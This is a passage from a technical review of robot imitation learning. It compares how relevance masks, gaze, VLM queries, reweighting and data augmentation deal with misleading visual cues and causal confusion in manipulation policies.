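|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0 | 11.3 |
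| GMD | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7 | 32.7 |

In the original games, OREO and GABRIL helped equally and worked well together. With the misleading number on the screen, adding GABRIL to OREO raised the improvement by 18 points, while adding OREO to GABRIL raised it by only 2.2. Gaze therefore contributed much more than OREO in the condition designed to cause confusion, where information about relevance should matter most.

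It did not remove the confusion, however. Averaged over the games, adding the number lowered scores by about 30% for cloning, 31% for OREO and 22% for GABRIL. The test may also have been easy for a gaze-based method. The paper describes the number as an addition to the training images, so the players probably never saw it, whereas a demonstrator might look at a large box beside a cup.

The mask is also coarse. In the Atari experiments γ was 15, presumably in pixels, so even a single spot is about 30 pixels wide in an 84-pixel frame. On a tabletop, a spot of that relative size could easily cover both the cup and the box. Also, φ measures only the strength of the features, and later layers can still give a weak feature a large weight.

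In the driving simulator CARLA, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained one policy per method on 200 demonstrations. GABRIL raised the driving score from 49.7 to 57.9 on routes from the training set and from 17.0 to 25.6 on new routes. Two older gaze methods scored 25.4 and 25.3 on the new routes, so GABRIL's lead over them there means little.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test GABRIL on manipulation. They cite earlier uses of gaze in manipulation, but warn that gaze data may be noisy or hard to collect when the expert works in an open environment instead of at a monitor. Collecting the data may be manageable, since in two games GABRIL still performed reasonably well with gaze data for only 20% of the recordings.

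### Reading the instruction or asking a model

The instruction is the easiest source to obtain, and it changes automatically with the task. CGVD, by Song and colleagues, uses it. Because the instruction doesn't depend on correlations in the demonstrations, it can separate the cup from the box. Its weakness is that people mention only what they need to, so when they instruct another person they leave out what the listener can already see.

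A VLM can fill in some of what the instruction omits. In BYOVLA, one query to GPT-4o takes less than three seconds and costs less than a cent. But in the eggplant task, GPT-4o often missed the metal lids on the stove, even though the prompt contained five worked examples. Hancock and colleagues think these omissions contributed to the remaining failures.

The result also depends on the question in the prompt. BYOVLA prompts the VLM for the objects that are not relevant to completing the task. *LENS* considers whether an object matters to the goal, whether it blocks a desired motion, and whether it will move or be affected. The last two criteria require the VLM to predict what the robot will do, which is harder than matching names.

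An experiment with a conventional controller gives some idea of how hard it is to identify the relevant objects. A robot had to push a block to a target position through a clutter of other blocks, and *LENS* queried GPT-4o again after each failure. Success reached 80%, but the successes were spread over three rounds of queries rather than concentrated in the first. The paper suggests that the first answer may leave out objects that the blocks will touch. *LENS* doesn't repeat the query when it edits images for a VLA.

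### Searching for the right mask by trial

The remaining option is to test which variables matter. de Haan and colleagues do this in three stages.

The method first describes each observation as a list of separate factors, X₁ to Xₙ. For images, these factors come from a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and whose training favors numbers that vary independently. The experiments used 30 factors for the games Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

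They then train one policy for all possible masks. Each training example uses a random mask G, with a 1 for every visible factor and a 0 for every hidden one, and the policy receives both the masked factors and the mask itself:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

This resembles OREO, except that the policy is told which factors are missing and that the final policy keeps one mask permanently.

With 30 factors there are about a billion masks, so the last stage cannot try them all. It assumes that each factor the mask keeps adds a fixed weight wᵢ to the total reward. It samples a mask, plays an episode with it, records the total reward, and estimates the weights by linear regression. Later masks include factors with higher weights more often. At the end, the policy keeps the factors with positive weights.

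If no reward is available, the program can use an expert instead. It collects the states where the masked policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and favours the masks whose policies match the expert's answers.

In two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, the search identified the true causes after tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy trained on the same kind of factors without the misleading number. The same network with every factor visible, which is equivalent to random dropping without choosing a mask, improved results only in UpNDown among the three games. This is direct evidence that choosing the mask provides a benefit beyond random dropping.

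Expert queries worked in the control tasks but not in the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. The search also needs well-separated factors. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar variables, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

In these experiments, running the policy was enough to break the misleading correlation, because the previous action shown on the screen was now the policy's own. But a cardboard box stays where people put it, so running the policy may not break a correlation with the box's position. The following success rates are invented to illustrate why this matters.

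| Objects visible to the policy | Box always beside the cup (%) | Box in random places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and box | 90 | 50 |
| Cup only | 90 | 90 |
| Box only | 90 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |

The regression weight of an object is the average success rate with it visible minus the average with it hidden. If the box always stands beside the cup, each has a weight of +40 points, and the search keeps both. If the box moves, the cup has a weight of +60 and the box −20, and the search keeps only the cup. Rewards therefore identify the relevant object only if someone varies the scene. Expert queries likewise have to include images with the box in a new place.

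Each trial also takes robot time. With N rollouts and random masks, the standard error of a weight can be as large as 1/√N. Distinguishing the box's −20 points from zero would take about 100 rollouts.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* avoids rewards and expert queries by using the experimenter's control over the starting state. The tabletop equivalent is moving the box before each demonstration. On CartPole and Reacher, two simple simulated tasks, the method performed nearly as well as a policy from which a person had removed the confusing variables.

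### Choices that people make in advance

Some methods that seem to find the relevant objects automatically depend on choices their designers made for a particular setting.

| Method | Source of relevance | Choices made by a person |
|---|---|---|
| CGVD | Instruction | Parsing rule, list of possible distractor categories |
| BYOVLA | VLM and sensitivity probe | Prompt, five worked examples, thresholds |
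| GABRIL | Gaze | Size and fading of the spots, weight of the gaze loss |
| VIOLA | Learned attention | Number of regions, 20 in simulation and 15 on the robot |
| de Haan and colleagues | Reward or expert | Number of factors, reward or expert answers |

Some of these are ordinary settings, but others reflect knowledge of which objects are relevant. The clearest example is CGVD's list of distractor categories, because someone who includes spatulas and forks has already worked out which objects could be mistaken for a spoon.

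BYOVLA's prompt does something similar with five examples, all from the kitchen used in the tests. Each example lists the objects and backgrounds that GPT-4o should call irrelevant. Hancock and colleagues expect images from other environments to work too, but they did not test this. They also derived a threshold of 5 mm from 60 scenes in a robot dataset, then lowered it to 2 mm after a few trials in their own kitchen.

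The number of regions, factors or slots limits what can count as a separate object. If two objects share a slot, no relevance set can keep one and drop the other. De Haan and colleagues judged reconstructions by eye and chose the smallest number of factors that still gave good ones, so their judgement of which details mattered influenced the factors before the search began.

The methods can still be useful, since writing a list of utensils is much less work than labelling every image. But a test in the designers' own kitchen does not show how well the same settings would work in another kitchen.

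### A glass between the spoon and the towel

Suppose the instruction is "put the spoon on the towel", a 12 cm tall glass stands halfway between them, and the towel lies near the edge of the table. The instruction mentions neither the glass nor the edge, but the robot has to account for both. It normally carries the spoon 8 cm above the table, so here it has to lift the spoon higher or go around the glass. It also has to release the spoon far enough from the edge.

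If a program erases the glass perfectly, the edited image is identical to an image of the same table without a glass. A policy that acts on the image alone then gives the same action in both cases, although the correct actions differ. Better training cannot solve this, because the input no longer shows whether a glass is there.

CGVD would keep the spoon, the towel and the robot in view. It would remove the glass only if the clutter list included glasses. A more complete list normally improves the method, but here it would make a collision more likely by hiding the glass.

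BYOVLA could hide the glass, but only from a policy that would have avoided it. GPT-4o might well call the glass irrelevant, since the task does not involve it. If the policy has learnt to steer around glasses, blurring the glass changes its predicted movement, so BYOVLA marks the glass for removal. If the policy ignores glasses, the glass stays in the image but has no effect. Hancock and colleagues did not test this case, because they chose distractors that left the robot's required path unchanged.

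A VLM asked what blocks the motion is more likely to keep the glass in the policy's input. Gaze could also help if glasses were among the objects in the demonstrations, because a person steering an arm past a glass will probably look at it. Rewards help only if they penalize collisions. If a test defines success as "spoon on towel", a robot that knocks the glass over on the way still succeeds.

The table edge is harder to put in a relevance set because it is not an object. GROOT's input has no points for the table unless someone marks the table. If the robot is bolted to the table, the edge always has the same coordinates, and a policy can learn to stay inside it without observing it. What the policy learned becomes wrong when the robot works at another table. In BYOVLA's worked examples, counters, sinks and stoves appear as irrelevant backgrounds, although an arm can collide with them.

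One solution is to use separate sets of objects for choosing the target and for avoiding collisions, as *LENS* does with a conventional planner. With a VLA, a separate collision check can stop the arm. But if the glass is masked from the policy's input, the policy may keep producing the same path, so the robot also needs a way to replan.

Masking obstacles may not hurt current VLAs much, since π0 often hit distractors even when they were visible. But a policy cannot learn to avoid obstacles from images that never show them.

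### How relevance changes during the task

Even a complete list of objects would not be correct for the whole task.

| Stage | What the action depends on | What it can usually ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Position of the spoon, obstacles on the way to it | Towel |
| Grasping | Angle of the handle, objects touching the spoon, height of the table | Towel, distant glass |
| Placing | Towel, position of the spoon in the gripper, glass, table edge | Where the spoon lay before |

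Learned attention can follow these changes because the policy recomputes it for every image. VIOLA's attention was strongest on the coffee capsule just before it picked the capsule up, and on the capsule, the gripper and the coffee machine just before it closed the machine. This pattern fits the task, but it does not prove that the actions depended on those regions.

GABRIL's masks also change from frame to frame. In the Atari games, with α at 0.7, a gaze point nine frames away has 4% of the weight of the current one. At the games' 10 to 20 frames per second, the mask therefore covers roughly half a second to a second on either side of the current frame. For a slow robot arm, this window might have to be longer to include the towel before the arm starts moving towards it.

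Most of the other methods choose the relevant objects once. GROOT uses one annotated image, de Haan and colleagues use one mask for the whole task, and BYOVLA normally queries GPT-4o and runs its probe only at the start. Hancock and colleagues also tried running the probe at every step and found no added benefit. In those tests, however, nothing in the scene moved by itself, and the arm started directly above the target. They expect repeated checks to help when people or other moving things are present. Excluding the GPT-4o query, BYOVLA's steps take about two seconds with Octo, which normally runs 13 times a second, so repeating them would slow the robot a great deal.

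A fixed set of objects has to contain everything that matters at any stage. In the spoon task, the towel therefore stays in view while the arm reaches for the spoon, although the towel is only a distractor at that stage. If the towel always lay in the same direction from the spoon in the demonstrations, the policy could still use the towel to find the spoon.

Changing the set at each stage would prevent this, but the system must then recognize the stage correctly. If it switches from grasping to placing too early and hides objects that no longer seem relevant, it may hide a fork next to the target just before the gripper closes on both. *LENS* avoids recognizing stages by revising its set after a time limit or an error. This suits a planner that can start again, but when an arm is carrying a spoon towards a glass, the system may not detect an error until there is a collision.

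## Misleading cues inside the task objects, and what varied data can do

Even a relevance set that is correct at every stage may not prevent causal confusion, because the misleading cue can belong to the target object itself. Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug by the handle. In the demonstrations, every red mug has its handle on the right and every blue mug has it on the left. The handle's position determines the correct side to approach from, but a policy that chooses the side by color also reproduces every demonstration. That policy will reach for the wrong side of a red mug whose handle is on the left.

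Selecting the mug correctly does not stop a policy from relying on its colour instead of its handle. Blacking out the background leaves both cues in the image, and CGVD, the method of Song and colleagues, is specifically designed to preserve the target's pixels. An object vector for the mug also describes both its colour and its shape. Hiding the whole mug at random, as OREO does, removes both cues at once, so it does not train the policy to favour the handle over the colour.

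A printed pattern or a shiny surface can mislead a policy in the same way. The target's usual position can also mislead it, because a mask around the mug still shows where the mug is.

Two of the earlier methods would solve the mug problem, but only because their designers also decided in advance that the motion should not depend on colour. GROOT represents the marked objects as three-dimensional points without colour, and OBEYED-VLA gives its policy a depth map.

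### Colour as a cue when nothing else distracts

No published experiment seems to build a misleading correlation into the target and then test the policy with the distractors hidden. The closest result comes from Vo and colleagues, who replaced colour with depth in OBEYED-VLA's already masked images and found a modest gain on unfamiliar objects.

*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured a much larger effect on a physical arm with four placement tasks, such as putting a slipper on a shelf. All 100 demonstrations used black objects. The policy completed 21 of 40 trials with black objects but none of 40 with the same kinds of object in other colours, even without added distractors. Colour never varied in training, so it carried no information about which action to take. The result therefore shows a severe distribution shift in the target object itself, not causal confusion in the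 strict sense.

*ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, separates colour from position by swapping the red and blue objects while leaving a green one in place. The model π0.5 touched the requested colour first in 69 of 80 trials. Another model, Motus, did so in only 32, and in 38 of 40 matched pairs of trials it touched the same colour first whether the instruction named red or blue.

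Motus touched red in 26 of 40 trials before red and blue swapped positions, and in 22 of 40 afterwards. A policy that favoured one position would have switched from red to blue. But according to the paper, these counts establish neither a general colour preference nor a causal position bias.

### Finding the object but reaching for its old place

The evidence that policies rely on the target's usual place is stronger. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the target and another object in five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs they tested closed it almost exclusively at the target's old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved target in 42 of 200 rollouts.

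In π0.5, the attention from the object's name in the instruction to the image followed the object to its new place, where it was 6.4 times the image average. By this measure the model had located the right object, but the arm mostly went elsewhere.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the action. In the first, image patches take in information from the instruction, and the part of the network that produces actions then uses those patches. In the second, that part uses the instruction directly. The table gives a stricter count, which excludes cases where the moved object was in another task's usual place.

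| Version of π0.5 | Reaches for the moved target, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The instruction can send the arm to two different places. The route through the image leads to the object, while the direct route leads to a memorized location. When the target was in its usual place, blocking the direct route had little effect, and the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 rollouts.

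Other objects were in view throughout, and one of them occupied the target's previous position. Masking them might have changed the results. But an image mask does not change the instruction, so it cannot remove a memory that the instruction triggers directly.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem without retraining. π0.5 produces an action by starting from random numbers and moving them in small steps along a predicted direction v. The correction replaces v with

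ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where v_g is the part of v that disappears when the route through the image is blocked, v_d is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked, and a and b set the strength of the correction. In one set of LIBERO tasks with moved targets, this raised the share of rollouts that reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Performance on the original tasks stayed largely the same.

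### Five counterexamples in a hundred

Varied data can break a cue's correlation with the correct action instead of hiding the cue. For the mugs, this means recording some red mugs with the handle on the left and some blue mugs with the handle on the right. If 5 of 100 demonstrations are such counterexamples, the colour rule fits 95% of the data and the handle rule fits 100%, so the handle rule now has the lower training loss.

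A network may still learn the colour rule first. Let h be +1 for a handle on the right and −1 for one on the left, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The correct action is h, and a linear policy predicts b_h·h + b_c·c, where b_h and b_c are the contributions of handle and colour. The correlation between h and c is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the colour signal is three times as strong as the handle signal, perhaps because colour covers the whole mug, gradient descent on the squared error changes the contributions at the rates

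db_h/dt = 1 − b_h − 0.9b_c

db_c/dt = 9(0.9 − 0.9b_h − b_c)

where t is training time in arbitrary units and 9 is the square of 3. Both contributions start at zero, so colour initially grows 8.1 times as fast. In the table, the correct output is 1 for both mugs, and a negative output means that the arm goes to the wrong side.

| Training time | Handle's contribution | Colour's contribution | Output, red mug with handle on right | Output, blue mug with handle on right |
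|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.91 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.94 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

At time 0.4 the policy already handles the 95 ordinary demonstrations well, and about 95% of the remaining error comes from the five counterexamples. The policy first chooses the correct side for those five at about time 3.2. With 20 counterexamples instead of five, it first does so at about time 0.7.

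The linear policy eventually learns the correct rule, but a larger network may not, because it could keep the colour rule and memorize the five exceptions, for instance by a scratch on each mug. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a feature's availability as how easily a network can use it, as distinct from how well the feature predicts the answer. The paper's theory implies that a simple nonlinear network has a lasting bias towards available features, while a linear one does not. It also reports that standard vision networks rely on incidental features more than the statistics of their training data justify.

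*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a misleading label becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label rises. If the same holds for robot policies, counterexamples help by making the colour rule both less accurate and slower to learn.

Reweighting can give more influence to the counterexamples already in a dataset. Counting each of the five counterexamples 19 times would remove the correlation completely, but half of the training signal would then come from five recordings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that rebalancing raised success from 44% to 84% in the bookshelf experiment with the misleading background colour.

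Another remedy controls which feature the network learns first. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping*, trained a policy on coloured three-dimensional points from a simulator. For the first fifth of training they replaced all colours with random noise, then gradually reduced the noise and removed it for the last fifth. They wanted the policy to learn shape first and still be able to use colour later, for example to tell a block from its container.

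In the linear mug example, training with random colours first works even without counterexamples. While the colours are random, the policy learns b_h = 1 and b_c = 0. When the true colours return, there is no error left to correct, so the colour contribution stays at zero. A loss based on probabilities never quite reaches zero, so it could bring back some dependence on colour. The complete system collected tableware in a canteen with 97.2% success over more than 10,000 operations, without demonstrations from that canteen, but this figure does not isolate the effect of the noise.

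### Diversity in large robot datasets

Xing and colleagues studied the same problem in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to have its own scenes, cameras and tasks. Of the collection's 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, so a policy can infer the task from the look of the room.

They measure the link between relevant factors u and irrelevant factors v by normalized mutual information, 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)), where I is the information that one gives about the other and H is the variety of each. For two sub-datasets that share nothing, this equals

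4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety inside the sub-datasets, in bits. One batch of red mugs with right handles and one of blue mugs with left handles give C = 0 and a score of 1.

The score can also fall when colour still fully predicts the handle's side. If each batch of mugs had four colours of its own, C would be 4 and the score would fall to 0.5, but every colour would still predict the side. Breaking the link requires colours that appear in both batches. Five counterexamples in 100 lower the score only to about 0.71.

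Even so, Xing and colleagues found in simulation that more varied camera angles within each sub-dataset reduced shortcuts, perhaps because a wide range of views is harder for a network to use as a simple cue. Variety tied to the task increased them. When they went from two to ten viewpoints by giving each task its own, a small VLA's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

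In an experiment on a physical arm, π0 was fine-tuned on two tasks with 20 demonstrations each. The left camera recorded only the tissue-bag task and the right camera only the snack-bag task, although both bags were always on the table. Each task was then tested with the other task's camera. The shortcut score in the table is a human rating of how far the policy performed the task paired with that camera in training.

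| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20 |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75 |
| Plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55 |

The third object worked best, even though it added no counterexample for either bag. It only taught the policy that a camera view does not determine the task. For the mugs, the equivalent would be green mugs with handles on both sides. A policy that learns to use the handle on green mugs has a rule that also fits the red and blue ones.

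Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between recorded scenes by editing the images, which reduced reliance on the shortcut in simulation and on the robot. Each robot test used only ten trials per condition. The misleading cues were the camera and the background, so none of these experiments tested a cue inside the target object.

### Recolouring the recordings

*ReShoot* comes closest to fixing the mug policy without new demonstrations. A VLM describes the recorded scene and changes one attribute in the description, such as an object's colour. A video generator then redraws both camera views to match, guided by the outlines in the recorded frames, and the VLM updates the instruction. The robot's recorded actions stay the same. This can supply the missing counterexample by turning a red mug with its handle on the right into a blue one with its handle on the same side.

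Kim and colleagues took the 100 demonstrations with black objects and redrew each one in seven other colour schemes. Success with recoloured objects rose from 0 to 19 out of 40, while success with black objects hardly changed (from 21 to 23 out of 40).

A second robot had learnt to pick up a red cube from 43 demonstrations. Each demonstration was then copied once, with a blue cube in place of the red one and the instruction changed to match. With both cubes on the table and a request for the blue one, adding the copies raised successes from 0 to 9 out of 21. With the red cube alone, successes fell from 14 to 10 out of 20, which could be due to chance.

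In simulation, training on a mix of recorded and redrawn demonstrations raised success under the scene changes in *LIBERO-Plus* from 82.3% to 85.5%. The largest gain, 22.5 points, was for new camera angles, which the edits did not target. The generator redraws the whole image from its outlines, so it changes much more than the chosen attribute. Training on redrawn demonstrations alone gave 64.3% success, which was worse than training on the recordings alone.

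Because the outlines keep every object where it was, recolouring cannot correct a policy that has memorized the target's usual place. Correcting it requires demonstrations in which the target is elsewhere and the robot must move differently to reach it.

### New backgrounds have the same blind spot as masks

Many augmentation methods change the scene but not the target. *RoboEngine* (2025) divides each image into robot, task objects and background, then generates a new background. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) renders a generated room or work surface consistently in all cameras and pastes the original robot and task objects on top. In the mug example, every new scene would still show a red mug with its handle on the right.

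Such methods can still help substantially with unfamiliar clutter. Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,793 demonstrations of three tasks, including folding a towel. Replacing half of the recordings with augmented versions raised the success rate with new distractors from 18.0% to 45.3% over 150 physical rollouts per policy type. Success in the original setting also rose, from 66.7% to 76.7%. They trained only one policy per task and data mixture, so some of these gains may reflect variation between training runs.

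In a separate comparison with longer training, the success rate with new distractors was 66.0% for *Augmentron*, 53.3% for *RoboEngine* and 52.0% for a simple baseline that distorted everything outside the protected objects. *Augmentron* had more training data than the other two. The similar results for *RoboEngine* and the baseline suggest that variety outside the target matters more than realism.

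### Direct comparisons with object selection

*Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* (Teoh, Patidar and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare comparison of augmentation and masking on the same tasks. The team recorded 50 demonstrations for each of eight physical tasks in front of a green screen, so that the background would be easy to replace. They trained ACT policies on the resulting data and tested them in three new locations, averaging 112 rollouts per task and method.

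| Treatment of the background | Average success in new locations (%) |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 55 |
| Blacked out in training and use | 58 |
| Generated scenes | 77 |
| Random textures | 91 |

Random textures beat masking on every task, but the masks were poor. Without the green screen, a trained network had to find the background, and the network often left parts of the background visible. The masked policy therefore received images unlike those it had trained on. A policy trained with random textures needs no mask when it runs, so it avoids this error. The segmentation models of 2026 might reduce masking's disadvantage. The comparison also covers only backgrounds, not misleading cues in the target object.

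*RoboAug* (2026) combines augmentation with a loss that trains the network to distinguish the target's region from the rest of the image. On one task it succeeded in 54.0% of rollouts across 170 new backgrounds, compared with 36.8% for an older augmentation method. In the experiment by Chavan and colleagues, pasted distractors also worked better when combined with target crops and attention guidance. There seems to be no such comparison for object vectors. Chapin and colleagues compared encoders with one another, not with augmented training data.

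### Which changes leave the action the same

An edited image inherits the recorded action, so someone has to decide which edits leave that action correct. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, state the condition as

a\*(s_c) = a\*(s_n)

where a\* is the expert's action, s_c the original observation and s_n the edited one. Recolouring a mug meets this condition if the instruction does not mention colour. Mirroring the image does not, because the handle changes sides and the recorded arm motion no longer fits. Rendering a ceramic mug as thin plastic might not either, if the gripper should then squeeze less.

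D'urso and colleagues point out that a shadow or surface texture may be irrelevant at one moment in a task and show an object's orientation at another. Randomizing the cue throughout the task would remove information the policy needs.

Once someone has defined the permitted edits, the policy's predictions can be used to choose which ones to add. D'urso and colleagues compare the policy's predicted actions before and after each edit, then select a small set of examples that change the action in different ways. In two simulated tasks, their original policies succeeded in 96% and 90% of clean scenes but on average only 30% and 32% of altered ones. Fine-tuning on 20 to 30 selected examples improved the policies more than fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen ones. The edits covered backgrounds, lighting, distractors and the surface under the objects, but not the colour of the target.

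The approaches therefore differ in what someone has to know before training.

| Approach | Knowledge needed in advance | Could it fix the mug policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Masks or object vectors | Which objects matter | No |
| Shape or depth without colour | That the motion never depends on colour | Yes |
| New backgrounds | Which objects to leave unchanged | No |
| Recoloured recordings | That the recorded action is correct for every new colour | Yes |
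| Reweighted recordings | Which demonstrations are counterexamples | Yes, if there are enough |
| New demonstrations with colour and handle varied independently | Which features to vary | Yes |

New demonstrations cost the most but require the least judgement about which action is correct, because the demonstrator performs it each time. Whoever collects them can vary the mug's colour, position and material without knowing which of these matter. With generated images, someone or something must first decide which properties to change. *ReShoot* has a VLM choose the edit, but its prompt lists six kinds of change to choose from, and changing the target's position is not one of them.
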